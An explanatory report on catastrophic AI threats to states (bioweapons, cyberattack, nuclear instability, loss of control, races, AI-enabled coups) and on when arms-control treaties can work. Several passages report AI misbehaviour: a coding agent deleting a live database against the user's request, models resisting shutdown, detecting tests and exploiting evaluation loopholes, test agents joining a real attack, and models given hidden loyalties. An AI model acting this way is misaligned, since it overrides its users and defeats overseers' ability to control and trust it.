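# Catastrophic national-security threats from advanced AI, and which of them a treaty could prevent

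## Which catastrophic threats from advanced AI do security analysts name?

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's strongest models, which can write software, answer expert questions in biology and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Since early 2025, American think tanks, technology executives and an international scientific panel have each published lists of the dangers such systems pose, and several of those dangers could be disastrous for a state. The lists overlap a good deal, although their writers were answering different questions. Most of the later disputes about what a treaty could forbid depend on a few technical terms, so those terms come first.

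### Models, weights and the words for what may come

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a program that consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Nobody writes its knowledge in by hand. In training, an algorithm feeds the network very large amounts of text, images and other data, and after each mistake it adjusts the strength of the connections so that the next output comes out a little better. Engineers call those strengths weights. When training ends, the weights are the model: a large file of numbers, which someone can copy or steal like any other file. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. (The series goes back to a mandate from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs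 it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers.)

Running a finished model is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, so a developer that has trained a model can run a great many copies of it at the same time. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains increasingly come from refinements after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, is therefore a less complete guide to a model's ability than it used to be.

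Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers and poorer countries benefit, but nobody can recall the weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model where no one monitors it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a largely Chinese group of contributors, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or training compute, because the boundary moves as the technology advances. People also expect or fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable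 than the best humans in nearly every field. Definitions of both terms vary, and some US officials say "superintelligence" when they mean AI in general.

### What makes a threat catastrophic for a state

A threat from AI is catastrophic for a state if it could cause mass deaths or take away the state's power to defend or govern itself. AI already does ordinary harm that doesn't endanger a country. Fraudsters use it to clone voices, and the World Internet Conference reports that in July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes.

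A threat can meet one of these two tests without meeting the other. An engineered pandemic might kill millions and leave every government in office. An attack that silently disabled a country's nuclear forces might kill nobody immediately but force the country to obey its rival. Scientists who study AI safety tend to think of the first kind of threat, and the World Internet Conference accordingly defines catastrophic risk by its danger to humanity's survival and development. Security analysts worry at least as much about the second kind, which explains much of the difference between the two groups' lists.

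### Four lists

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, produced the list that people in Washington probably cite most. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a Senate armed services subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper that he and his colleague Joel Predd had published the month before. He asked the senators to imagine that a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones, available at the touch of a button. Five problems follow, in his account:

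- A "wonder weapon" appears suddenly and gives its owner a decisive first move. His example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
- Military power shifts more gradually, as armed forces adopt AGI at scale and the balance tips between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass. Here Mitre leans on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has counted for more than inventing it.
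- Nonexperts gain a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons.
- An AI system gains enough autonomy to act as a player in its own right, possibly against its operators' intentions and while resisting shutdown.
- The race for AGI itself makes the world unstable, because states act on what they believe their rivals are about to achieve.

In the same month, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper sorts threats by who or what might cause them: rival states, terrorists, or AI systems that nobody controls any longer. A rival with a large lead could build "superweapons" and upset the balance of power. Widely available AI hackers and AI virologists would make it easier for terrorists to cause mass harm.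 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring rival states by threatening sabotage, and are sceptical of a moratorium.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked the narrower question of how AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and sets out five mechanisms: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Two of the five are hardly threats in themselves. Faster growth, for example, is a threat only when the other side grows more.

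Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into three categories by how the harm arises. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include the effects of wide adoption on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

| Threat | Mitre | Hendrycks and colleagues | CNAS | Bengio and colleagues |
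|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons made by small groups | Under empowered nonexperts | Terrorists with AI virologists | Not among the mechanisms | Malicious use |
| Cyberattack | As a state's first strike, and as malware from nonexperts | AI hackers in the hands of rogue actors | No separate heading; new military capabilities is the nearest | Malicious use |
| Nuclear instability | No separate heading | Implied by superweapons | No separate heading | No heading |
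| Loss of control | Artificial entities | One of three main threats | One of five mechanisms | Malfunctions |
| A rival's decisive advantage | Wonder weapons and systemic shifts | One of three main threats | Economic, informational and military mechanisms | No heading |
| War caused by the race | Instability | Higher odds of great-power conflict | A consequence of the race, outside the five mechanisms | No heading |

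Loss of control is the only threat with a heading in all four columns, though it is also the one sceptics most often call science fiction. The agreement extends to China, at least among the experts who wrote for the World Internet Conference. They define catastrophic risk mainly in terms of loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, most of which an American defence analyst would recognise.

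The gaps come more from what the writers were asked to cover than from any disagreement about the facts. The scientific report has no chapter on war or rivalry between states. It grew out of a summit whose declaration covered misuse, control and cybersecurity, and governments that would not agree about each other's intentions can still nominate people to review evidence on malware. The Chinese-led group acknowledges that military AI matters but sets it aside. CNAS, by contrast, focuses on the balance of power between the US and China, so it leaves out terrorists. A group with a home-made pathogen might kill a great many people in both countries without obviously shifting that balance. RAND covers the widest range of threats of the four, although Mitre's testimony gives no probabilities and does not rank the five problems.

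### Observed events and arguments

Cyberattack is the best-documented of these threats. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But nobody has observed an AI-assisted attack that disabled a country, so the catastrophic version of this threat is still an extrapolation. It is also unsettled whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools.

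In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This result is weaker evidence than a demonstration that they would. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to judge how far material obstacles, such as obtaining and handling the ingredients, would still stop an attacker who had all the instructions.

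The same scientists, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. But they reported that models more often told tests apart from real use and found loopholes in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release. Their judgement now looks dated. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test had joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

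The case for threats between states rests almost wholly on argument. No country has gained a decisive military advantage from AI, and no AI race has ended in war. CNAS calls its method "informed speculation", and Mitre reasons from the Cold War and the history of military technology. This does not make the arguments bad, since analysts in 1946 had no nuclear exchange to study either. But history can support different conclusions. According to a paper on AI and international security hosted by OpenAI, broad technological advances and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons did. If that pattern holds, slow decline is a more likely danger than a sudden wonder weapon.

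The threats that could end a state's independence are the least documented, while the best-documented threats have so far done states little damage. The World Internet Conference similarly finds that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already cause real harm, but that the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agreement before the danger arrives. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma", because governments may lock in useless measures if they act early but may be left exposed if they wait for proof.

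### Six threats from outside, or from no one

The two tests (mass deaths, or loss of the power to defend or govern) narrow the lists to six threats. They exclude lost jobs, weakened critical thinking and unreliable chatbots. These may do great harm, but the harm builds up over years and governments can correct course. Influence over the world's information counts only as one part of a rival's advantage.

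Biological weapons come first because small groups could make them without a state. A model can explain the steps and help when something goes wrong, so more people could do work that once required trained specialists. Mitre distinguishes knowing how to build such a weapon from actually building it, but he expects AI agents and advances in related fields to make building it easier too.

Advanced AI could enable two kinds of cyberattack. An amateur could use it to produce expert-level malware, or a state could direct thousands or millions of copies of a skilled AI programmer at an enemy's power grid, banks and military networks at once. The states that would have to sign a treaty want the second capability for themselves but see little benefit in anyone having the first.

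None of the four lists gives nuclear instability its own heading, though it arguably deserves one. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike force, weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. If a state believed that its rival's AI could locate its submarines or paralyse its command system, it would have a reason to put its weapons on higher alert, or in a crisis to fire before losing them, even if the belief were false. The political scientist James Fearon examines nuclear deterrence in a collection of papers on the AGI race that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

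Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Unlike the other five threats, it can happen without anyone intending harm. A state can be harmed by a loss of control at its own laboratory or at someone else's.

A rival's decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to disarm or coerce the others. The lead could be military, as with the superweapons that worry Hendrycks and colleagues, or economic. RAND researchers use the term "decisive economic advantage" for the point at which an early lead in AGI turns into lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Analysts disagree about how likely either kind of lead is. CNAS stresses that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still need to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to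 do so.

The race to build advanced AI can cause a war even if the sceptics are right that it won't give anyone a decisive advantage, because a state that believes its rival is months from an unbeatable position may attack while it still can. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider an all-out race driven by expectations of an overwhelming first-mover advantage to be a serious danger to the United States in itself. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts disagree about whether the worst period is the rapid race or the ambiguous time before AGI, when no one can tell who is close. CNAS allows that AGI may arrive without any distinct or visible moment, so the ambiguity may last longer than people expect.

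In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that measures against one of the six can make another worse. For example, moving all frontier development into one secret government laboratory would keep the weights away from terrorists, but it would also alarm every rival and give whoever ran the laboratory extraordinary power.

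### A seizure of power from within

None of the four lists gives that last danger its own heading. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave it the fullest treatment in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They start from the premise that a coup has always needed people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and enough refusals can make it fail. Advanced AI could remove that check, including in established democracies, and they describe several ways this might happen.

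A head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him, leaving nobody whose refusal would matter. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models. For example, military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test, then turn on the government after the army had deployed them. A few senior people in a company or the state could also keep exclusive use of systems that surpass humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and build up their position until they were ready to seize power. These scenarios involve systems that do not yet exist in the required form, but the premise that coups need people's cooperation comes from ordinary political history. The scenarios do not require AI to have goals of its own.

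A treaty between states would do little to prevent this threat. It would bind governments, but the likely offender here is the head of the government, one of its commanders or a company on which it depends. If the plot succeeded, the plotters would then represent the country under the treaty. Inspection would not help much either. Foreign inspectors might count chips or check the size of a training run, but neither would show whose orders the finished system follows, and few governments would let outsiders examine their military software to find out. A limit on capability would give some indirect protection, because it would ban systems that a would-be dictator could use. A treaty that confined advanced AI to one or two state projects could increase the threat by creating the exclusive access that plotters need.

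Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose domestic safeguards. They want AI developers to write and enforce rules against using models to seize power, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several institutions so that no single group has exclusive access. They want governments to adopt principles for the state's own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers so that one corrupted model cannot control all of those systems.

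Splitting supply and access looks like the most reliable of these measures, since it works even if someone at the top is dishonest. The rules are weaker where the people who enforce them have a motive to break them, and an audit may miss a loyalty that its designer meant to hide. A legislature can impose any of these measures while leaders still need human cooperation to govern, but it would have much less leverage over a leader who no longer needed it.

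## When can a treaty stop a weapon before it exists?

To prevent any of the six threats, a treaty would have to bind states before anyone had built or used the dangerous systems. Political scientists call this preventive arms control. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, and AI has revived it. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative whose organisers want governments, AI firms and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices become hard to change.

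A treaty is easier to agree on before a weapon exists, because no army has built its plans around the weapon, no factory depends on it, and nobody knows which side would end up ahead. But negotiators have to forbid something nobody has seen.

### Six conditions

Past agreements, and the theory that political scientists have built on them, suggest that a ban of this kind can hold if:

- negotiators can define the forbidden thing in advance, in words that will still fit when it arrives;
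- each state gains more from everyone's restraint than from having the thing itself;
- observers can tell it apart from civilian technology;
- checking doesn't expose too many other secrets;
- few actors have to comply;
- the other parties find a breach before it pays.

A treaty has to define the weapon broadly enough that engineers can't build something just outside the definition, but not so broadly that it covers ordinary industry. The number of parties also matters, because each additional country might cheat and has secrets that inspectors might expose.

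Good inspection can't make a treaty work if a state would rather have the weapon. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI verification for the security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) accepts that checking cannot create a shared interest in restraint. He analyses a deal in which the United States and China would each declare their large training runs. He thinks even this modest deal makes sense only if neither side expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that expected a monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival.

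### How likely detection has to be

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how good the checking has to be. Suppose that a state gains G from a breach that nobody detects and loses L from one that the others detect, and that the chance of detection is p. On average, cheating then brings it (1 − p) × G − p × L. A state that weighs only this average has no reason to cheat if the result is zero or less, which is the case when

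p ≥ G / (G + L)

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Loss from detected cheating (L) | Chance of detection needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 |

With L at 5, inspectors need to catch two cheats in three when the prize is 10, and about nineteen in twenty when it is 100. Heavier penalties would lower these rates, but sceptics of arms control doubt that governments will impose them. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) contends that the US government typically hesitates to expose and punish violations because it wants to protect negotiations. This claim has some merit. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not withdraw until 2019.

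A state that gains a decisive advantage may be impossible to punish. In that case, L shrinks as G grows, and p has to be close to 1.

Detection counts towards p only if it comes in time. Daley observes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other side learns of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. A treaty on AI would therefore need checks during training and a quick way to challenge a suspicious result.

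In practice, governments settle p by bargaining. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In Daley's account, each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

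### Why inspections can endanger the state that admits them

If a high p is so valuable, it is odd that states don't simply use inspections to raise it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from this puzzle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Military spending was about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power by agreement for much less. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect.

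Their answer comes from a mathematical model of two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state either makes an offer on the disputed issue or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to invest in weapons. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Without a deal, the arming state invests whenever it can, because new weapons would force the watching state to offer better terms. The watching state may respond with war or an arms race, and both sides bear the cost.

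Suppose instead that the two agree on a limit which the watching state checks only with its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. It holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that the watching state spots an investment, and S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict. W is what the cheat could expect once it had the new weapon, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ is the weight both states give to the next round. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the weapon works and its owner reveals it or because monitors find the programme first. This comparison is much the same as the one between G and L. It explains why a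 promise to hold at most a hundred nuclear weapons needs less scrutiny than a promise to hold none, since the hundred-and-first weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

If spies and satellites can't make τ high enough, the arming state can admit inspectors, which makes the bargain an open deal. Inspectors looking for a forbidden weapon also see where the air defences are, how much ammunition is left or who guards the president, all of which would help the watching state in a war. An open deal must therefore also keep the watching state from learning so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the bargain. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more transparency than the arming state can safely allow.

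In the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch more than 80 percent of breaches would also show the inspecting side how to win a war. With a prize of 10, the two sides can agree on inspections that catch between 67 and 80 percent of breaches. With a prize of 100, inspections must catch at least 95 percent, so no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

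In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing beyond whether a state is complying, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state could respond to a breach as fast as it would have without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman report that similar results hold when both states can arm. This may be too optimistic for AI, because a country whose laboratories had stood idle under a treaty might need a long time to catch up.

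Iraq is their most painful example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To prove the suspension, it would have had to give them access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Saddam's opponents, who were trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and war followed in 2003.

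Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could easily see them. They never managed to limit aircraft or armies, because countries could convert civilian factories and mobilize conscripts too quickly for outside observers to keep up. Britain also refused inspections because they would have revealed its military shortages, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

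The American and Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show that negotiators can sometimes find inspections that both sides will accept. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It then narrowed its demand to one production plant and devised a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the plant, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The two sides reached agreement in 1987.

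The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off between transparency and security clearly matters. But three settings can't show how often it is what stops a deal. NIPP would give a simpler explanation, that hostile states don't give up weapons their aims require. According to Coe and Vaynman, a rival's aims stop mattering once its cheating is sure to be detected and draw a response. The disagreement is mostly about that response, which Coe and Vaynman assume in their model and NIPP does not expect.

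### Why AI may lie in a dead zone

Some technologies make the trade-off much harsher than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies, from firearms to satellites, on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's appearance, how armies develop and deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. The more it has spread, the more an inspector checking it also learns about the rest of the armed forces and economy.

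Some technologies changed category over time, which gives 29 cases in all.

| Type of technology | Main obstacle | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, little integrated | Hardly any | Long-range missiles since 1970; early satellites | Agreements, some without inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, little integrated | Detecting a breach | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections |
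| Easy to distinguish, widely integrated | Exposing other secrets | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Limited agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, widely integrated | Both | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the dead zone. Satellites entered it as they became more capable. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and commercial and military users both depended on orbital systems. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the American space shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the United States couldn't find a safe way to prove that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

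In their chapter for the Perry World House collection of September 2025, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. The same algorithm can route parcels or coordinate a swarm of attack drones. To tell which, an inspector might need to see the code, the training data and the plans for its use, and these could reveal weaknesses across the armed forces and the economy. This is why they reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft when they visit a civilian nuclear plant.

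The argument has a gap because it extrapolates from Vaynman and Volpe's data, which cover weapons and the platforms that carry them. They left out enabling technologies such as electricity, arguing that states have had little reason to limit them. In the 2025 chapter they compare AI with electricity, so AI is arguably the kind of technology their data leave out.

An AI treaty could also limit military and civilian uses together, without having to distinguish between them. Coe and Vaynman mention in passing that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies might have been able to check such a ban, but the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great. Similarly, if a treaty limited all very large training runs, inspectors would not have to determine what a model was for. Whether states would accept the economic loss depends on how much their economies come to rely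 on such models.

Daley places computing hardware between the easy and the hard cases. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs power and cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, so it is much easier to find than software. But the same cluster may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day. Monitors who counted its chips and measured its use might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power.

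Daley adds that better monitoring tools can make agreement harder. Future AI systems may be able to infer the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments from logs that look harmless today. A government that fears this will share less data, so its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access, which renews the fear. His remedy is "filterability", meaning that monitors learn whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that the inspected state can check what information they took. He calls it conjecture whether this can work against another state's intelligence services. Hardware therefore offers a way around part of the dead-zone argument, but it does not solve the problem of protecting secrets.

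### A cartel of states and firms

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping AI-equipped weapons visibly different from civilian machines, rather than restricting AI itself. Technical progress mostly makes this harder. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it might pass for a cargo vessel. But policy has made weapons easier to distinguish before, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets used the same kinds of launch pads as nuclear missiles. By the 1970s, both countries had moved missiles into hardened silos to protect them from attack, which also made them easy to tell apart from space rockets and count.

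For AI, the standards would come from what Vaynman and Volpe call a cartel, a club of leading states and companies. Members could require military AI systems to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinct hardware, come from laboratories with no link to civilian networks, and reach decisions by steps that people can follow. Auditors would verify these features. Other countries would get advanced military AI from members only if they adopted the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Vaynman and Volpe argue that one dominant state could not enforce these rules because AI has too few choke points, and that a pact between two powers would leave out other capable states and the firms that do most AI development.

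The firms would mostly join out of self-interest. Wood with a Forest Stewardship Council label sells at a higher price. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Under the Kimberley Process, which tracks rough diamonds, governments supply customs checks that traders could never organise for themselves. AI developers might similarly accept the cartel's rules in exchange for military contracts and a say in how governments draft those rules.

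Vaynman and Volpe concede that the cartel depends on assuming that no state can gain a decisive first-mover advantage from AGI, that the rewards of cheating are small and short-lived, and that the rules don't force companies to disclose important secrets. In the illustration above, they assume that G is low. The cartel would therefore be most likely to work where a treaty was least urgent, and it might break down as soon as governments came to believe in a wonder weapon.

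The markings identify only the systems of states that follow the rules. A state with something to hide would leave the watermark off and call its system civilian. To catch it, auditors would have to examine unmarked civilian systems, the intrusive inspection that the cartel was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe expect early standards to make later deception harder, as nuclear safeguards did for Iran. That is plausible for missiles and ships, but less so for software that someone can copy in minutes.

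Exclusion from the club would also hurt only those who need its technology. Vaynman and Volpe cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models despite American restrictions on chips, as evidence that the United States can't contain the technology alone. Capable open-weight models would similarly weaken a cartel. Even a successful cartel would do little about a terrorist with an AI virologist, or a civilian model that escapes its developer's control.

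### Five attempts since 1899

Of five well-known attempts to stop a weapon early, only the 1995 ban on blinding lasers seems to have changed what armies were about to do. The other successes came mostly where states didn't much want the weapon at the time. The ratings in the table are judgements, and some are debatable.

| | Definable in advance | Restraint worth more than the weapon | Distinct from civilian technology | Safe to check | Few actors | Breach found before it pays |
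|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Yes | Only while balloons were of little use | Yes, once in use | Yes, without inspections | Yes | No |
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | Yes | Not for Moscow | No | Not for Moscow | Yes | Perhaps |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the time | Yes, from outside | Yes | Probably |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Only by purpose | Not for Moscow | No | No | No | No |
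| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes, by design | Yes, for most | In part | Treaty required no checks | Yes | In part |

Russia put aerial bombing on the agenda of the first Hague peace conference when balloons were hard to steer and nobody had yet flown an aeroplane. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1) to Prohibit for the Term of Five Years the Launching*, dated 29 July 1899, banned attacks with bombs or shells from balloons or by similar new methods. But it bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed as soon as an outsider joined in. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, it was in force from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. The American delegate William Crozier had pressed for the time limit because he thought more accurate airships might shorten wars. States renewed the ban in 1907, and UK Treaty Series' *International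 Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) gives the British ratification as 27 November 1909. France, Germany and Russia stayed out. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed cities from 1914. States had agreed to the original ban when they had little interest in the weapon, and the major air powers abandoned the idea once aircraft became useful.

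The United States had already built the atomic bomb when it proposed the Baruch Plan, but the plan might have stopped other countries from building their own. Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. The American experts who designed the scheme had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic industries, because the same plants serve power stations and bombs. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first.

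On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both sides wanted the weapon, so neither held back. Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and foreign managers in Soviet mines and factories would have exposed a closed and devastated country, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. But under the American offer, Stalin would also have had to reveal his secrets while the United States still had the only bombs.

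The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect that October, met more of the conditions. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space, but it doesn't forbid conventional weapons in orbit or ballistic missiles that pass through space. It doesn't provide for inspecting satellites, and the United States accepted this because its intelligence agencies were confident they would notice a violation. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1966 American assessment that a Soviet programme of orbital bombs would be extremely difficult to conceal.

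No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in space, but the Outer Space Treaty is only part of the reason. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only briefly, and it costs more and hits less accurately than a missile in a silo. The Soviet Union did deploy a missile that could travel part of the way round the Earth, and argued that the missile complied with the treaty because it never completed an orbit. So the treaty mostly banned something states already had little interest in, and made it harder for them to change their minds later. Interest may be returning. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this, and in April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

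The Biological Weapons Convention of 10 April 1972 is the clearest failure. States that join it promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a state is breaking the treaty therefore depends on its purpose, and a fermenter looks the same whatever its owner intends. The negotiators included no inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

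The United States gave up little by signing, because President Nixon had already ended its offensive programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official keepers, expanded its own. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years outside scientists could not determine whether that was true. The West learned the scale of the programme only when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

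In the formula, both p and L were close to zero. American disarmament may even have made cheating more valuable, because a cheater would have had the weapon to itself. The convention formalized a decision the United States had already made, and it did not restrain the Soviet Union at all. It probably did more elsewhere, by giving governments with little interest in germ weapons a legal reason not to acquire them and by making open possession disreputable. Vaynman and Volpe consider it the only agreement ever reached inside their dead zone, and a badly flawed one.

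Blinding lasers were much closer to being used in war when states banned them. By 1995 the US Army was developing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and a Chinese manufacturer had offered a portable blinding weapon at arms fairs. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban for years. The United States had long resisted one, but it changed its position in September 1995 and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the following month. On 13 October 1995 states adopted a protocol that forbids using lasers designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or transferring them to anyone else. The protocol took effect in July 1998 as part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states now discuss autonomous weapons.

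Here the negotiations do seem to have caused restraint, since at least one army stopped a programme already under way. No army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon of war. But the protocol required little. It contains no inspections and no outright ban on development, and it exempts accidental blinding by other military lasers, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and bomb-guidance lasers. Blinding individual soldiers also rarely decides a battle, so G was low enough that even a modest chance of exposure and disgrace could outweigh it.

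## Can a treaty keep small groups from building biological weapons with AI?

An agreement between states can reach a cult or terrorist cell only through what each government does at home, such as making suppliers check their customers. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, worked because the armies that might have used them answered to governments that signed it. How much domestic measures could achieve against small groups depends on how much AI improves those groups' chances of building a biological weapon, which researchers have only begun to measure.

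### What a model can and cannot supply

Successful biological attacks are very rare. The usual explanation, given in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that most people don't want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fears that AI will give the missing expertise to people who already have the motive.

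An attacker needs a plan, ingredients, a laboratory and someone who can do the practical work. A general-purpose model helps mainly with the plan, because it can pull together scattered published knowledge for a beginner. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity group SecureBio sees a stark difference between asking a model one question and hunting for the pieces with a search engine, though sceptics used to argue that a search engine offers the same facts.

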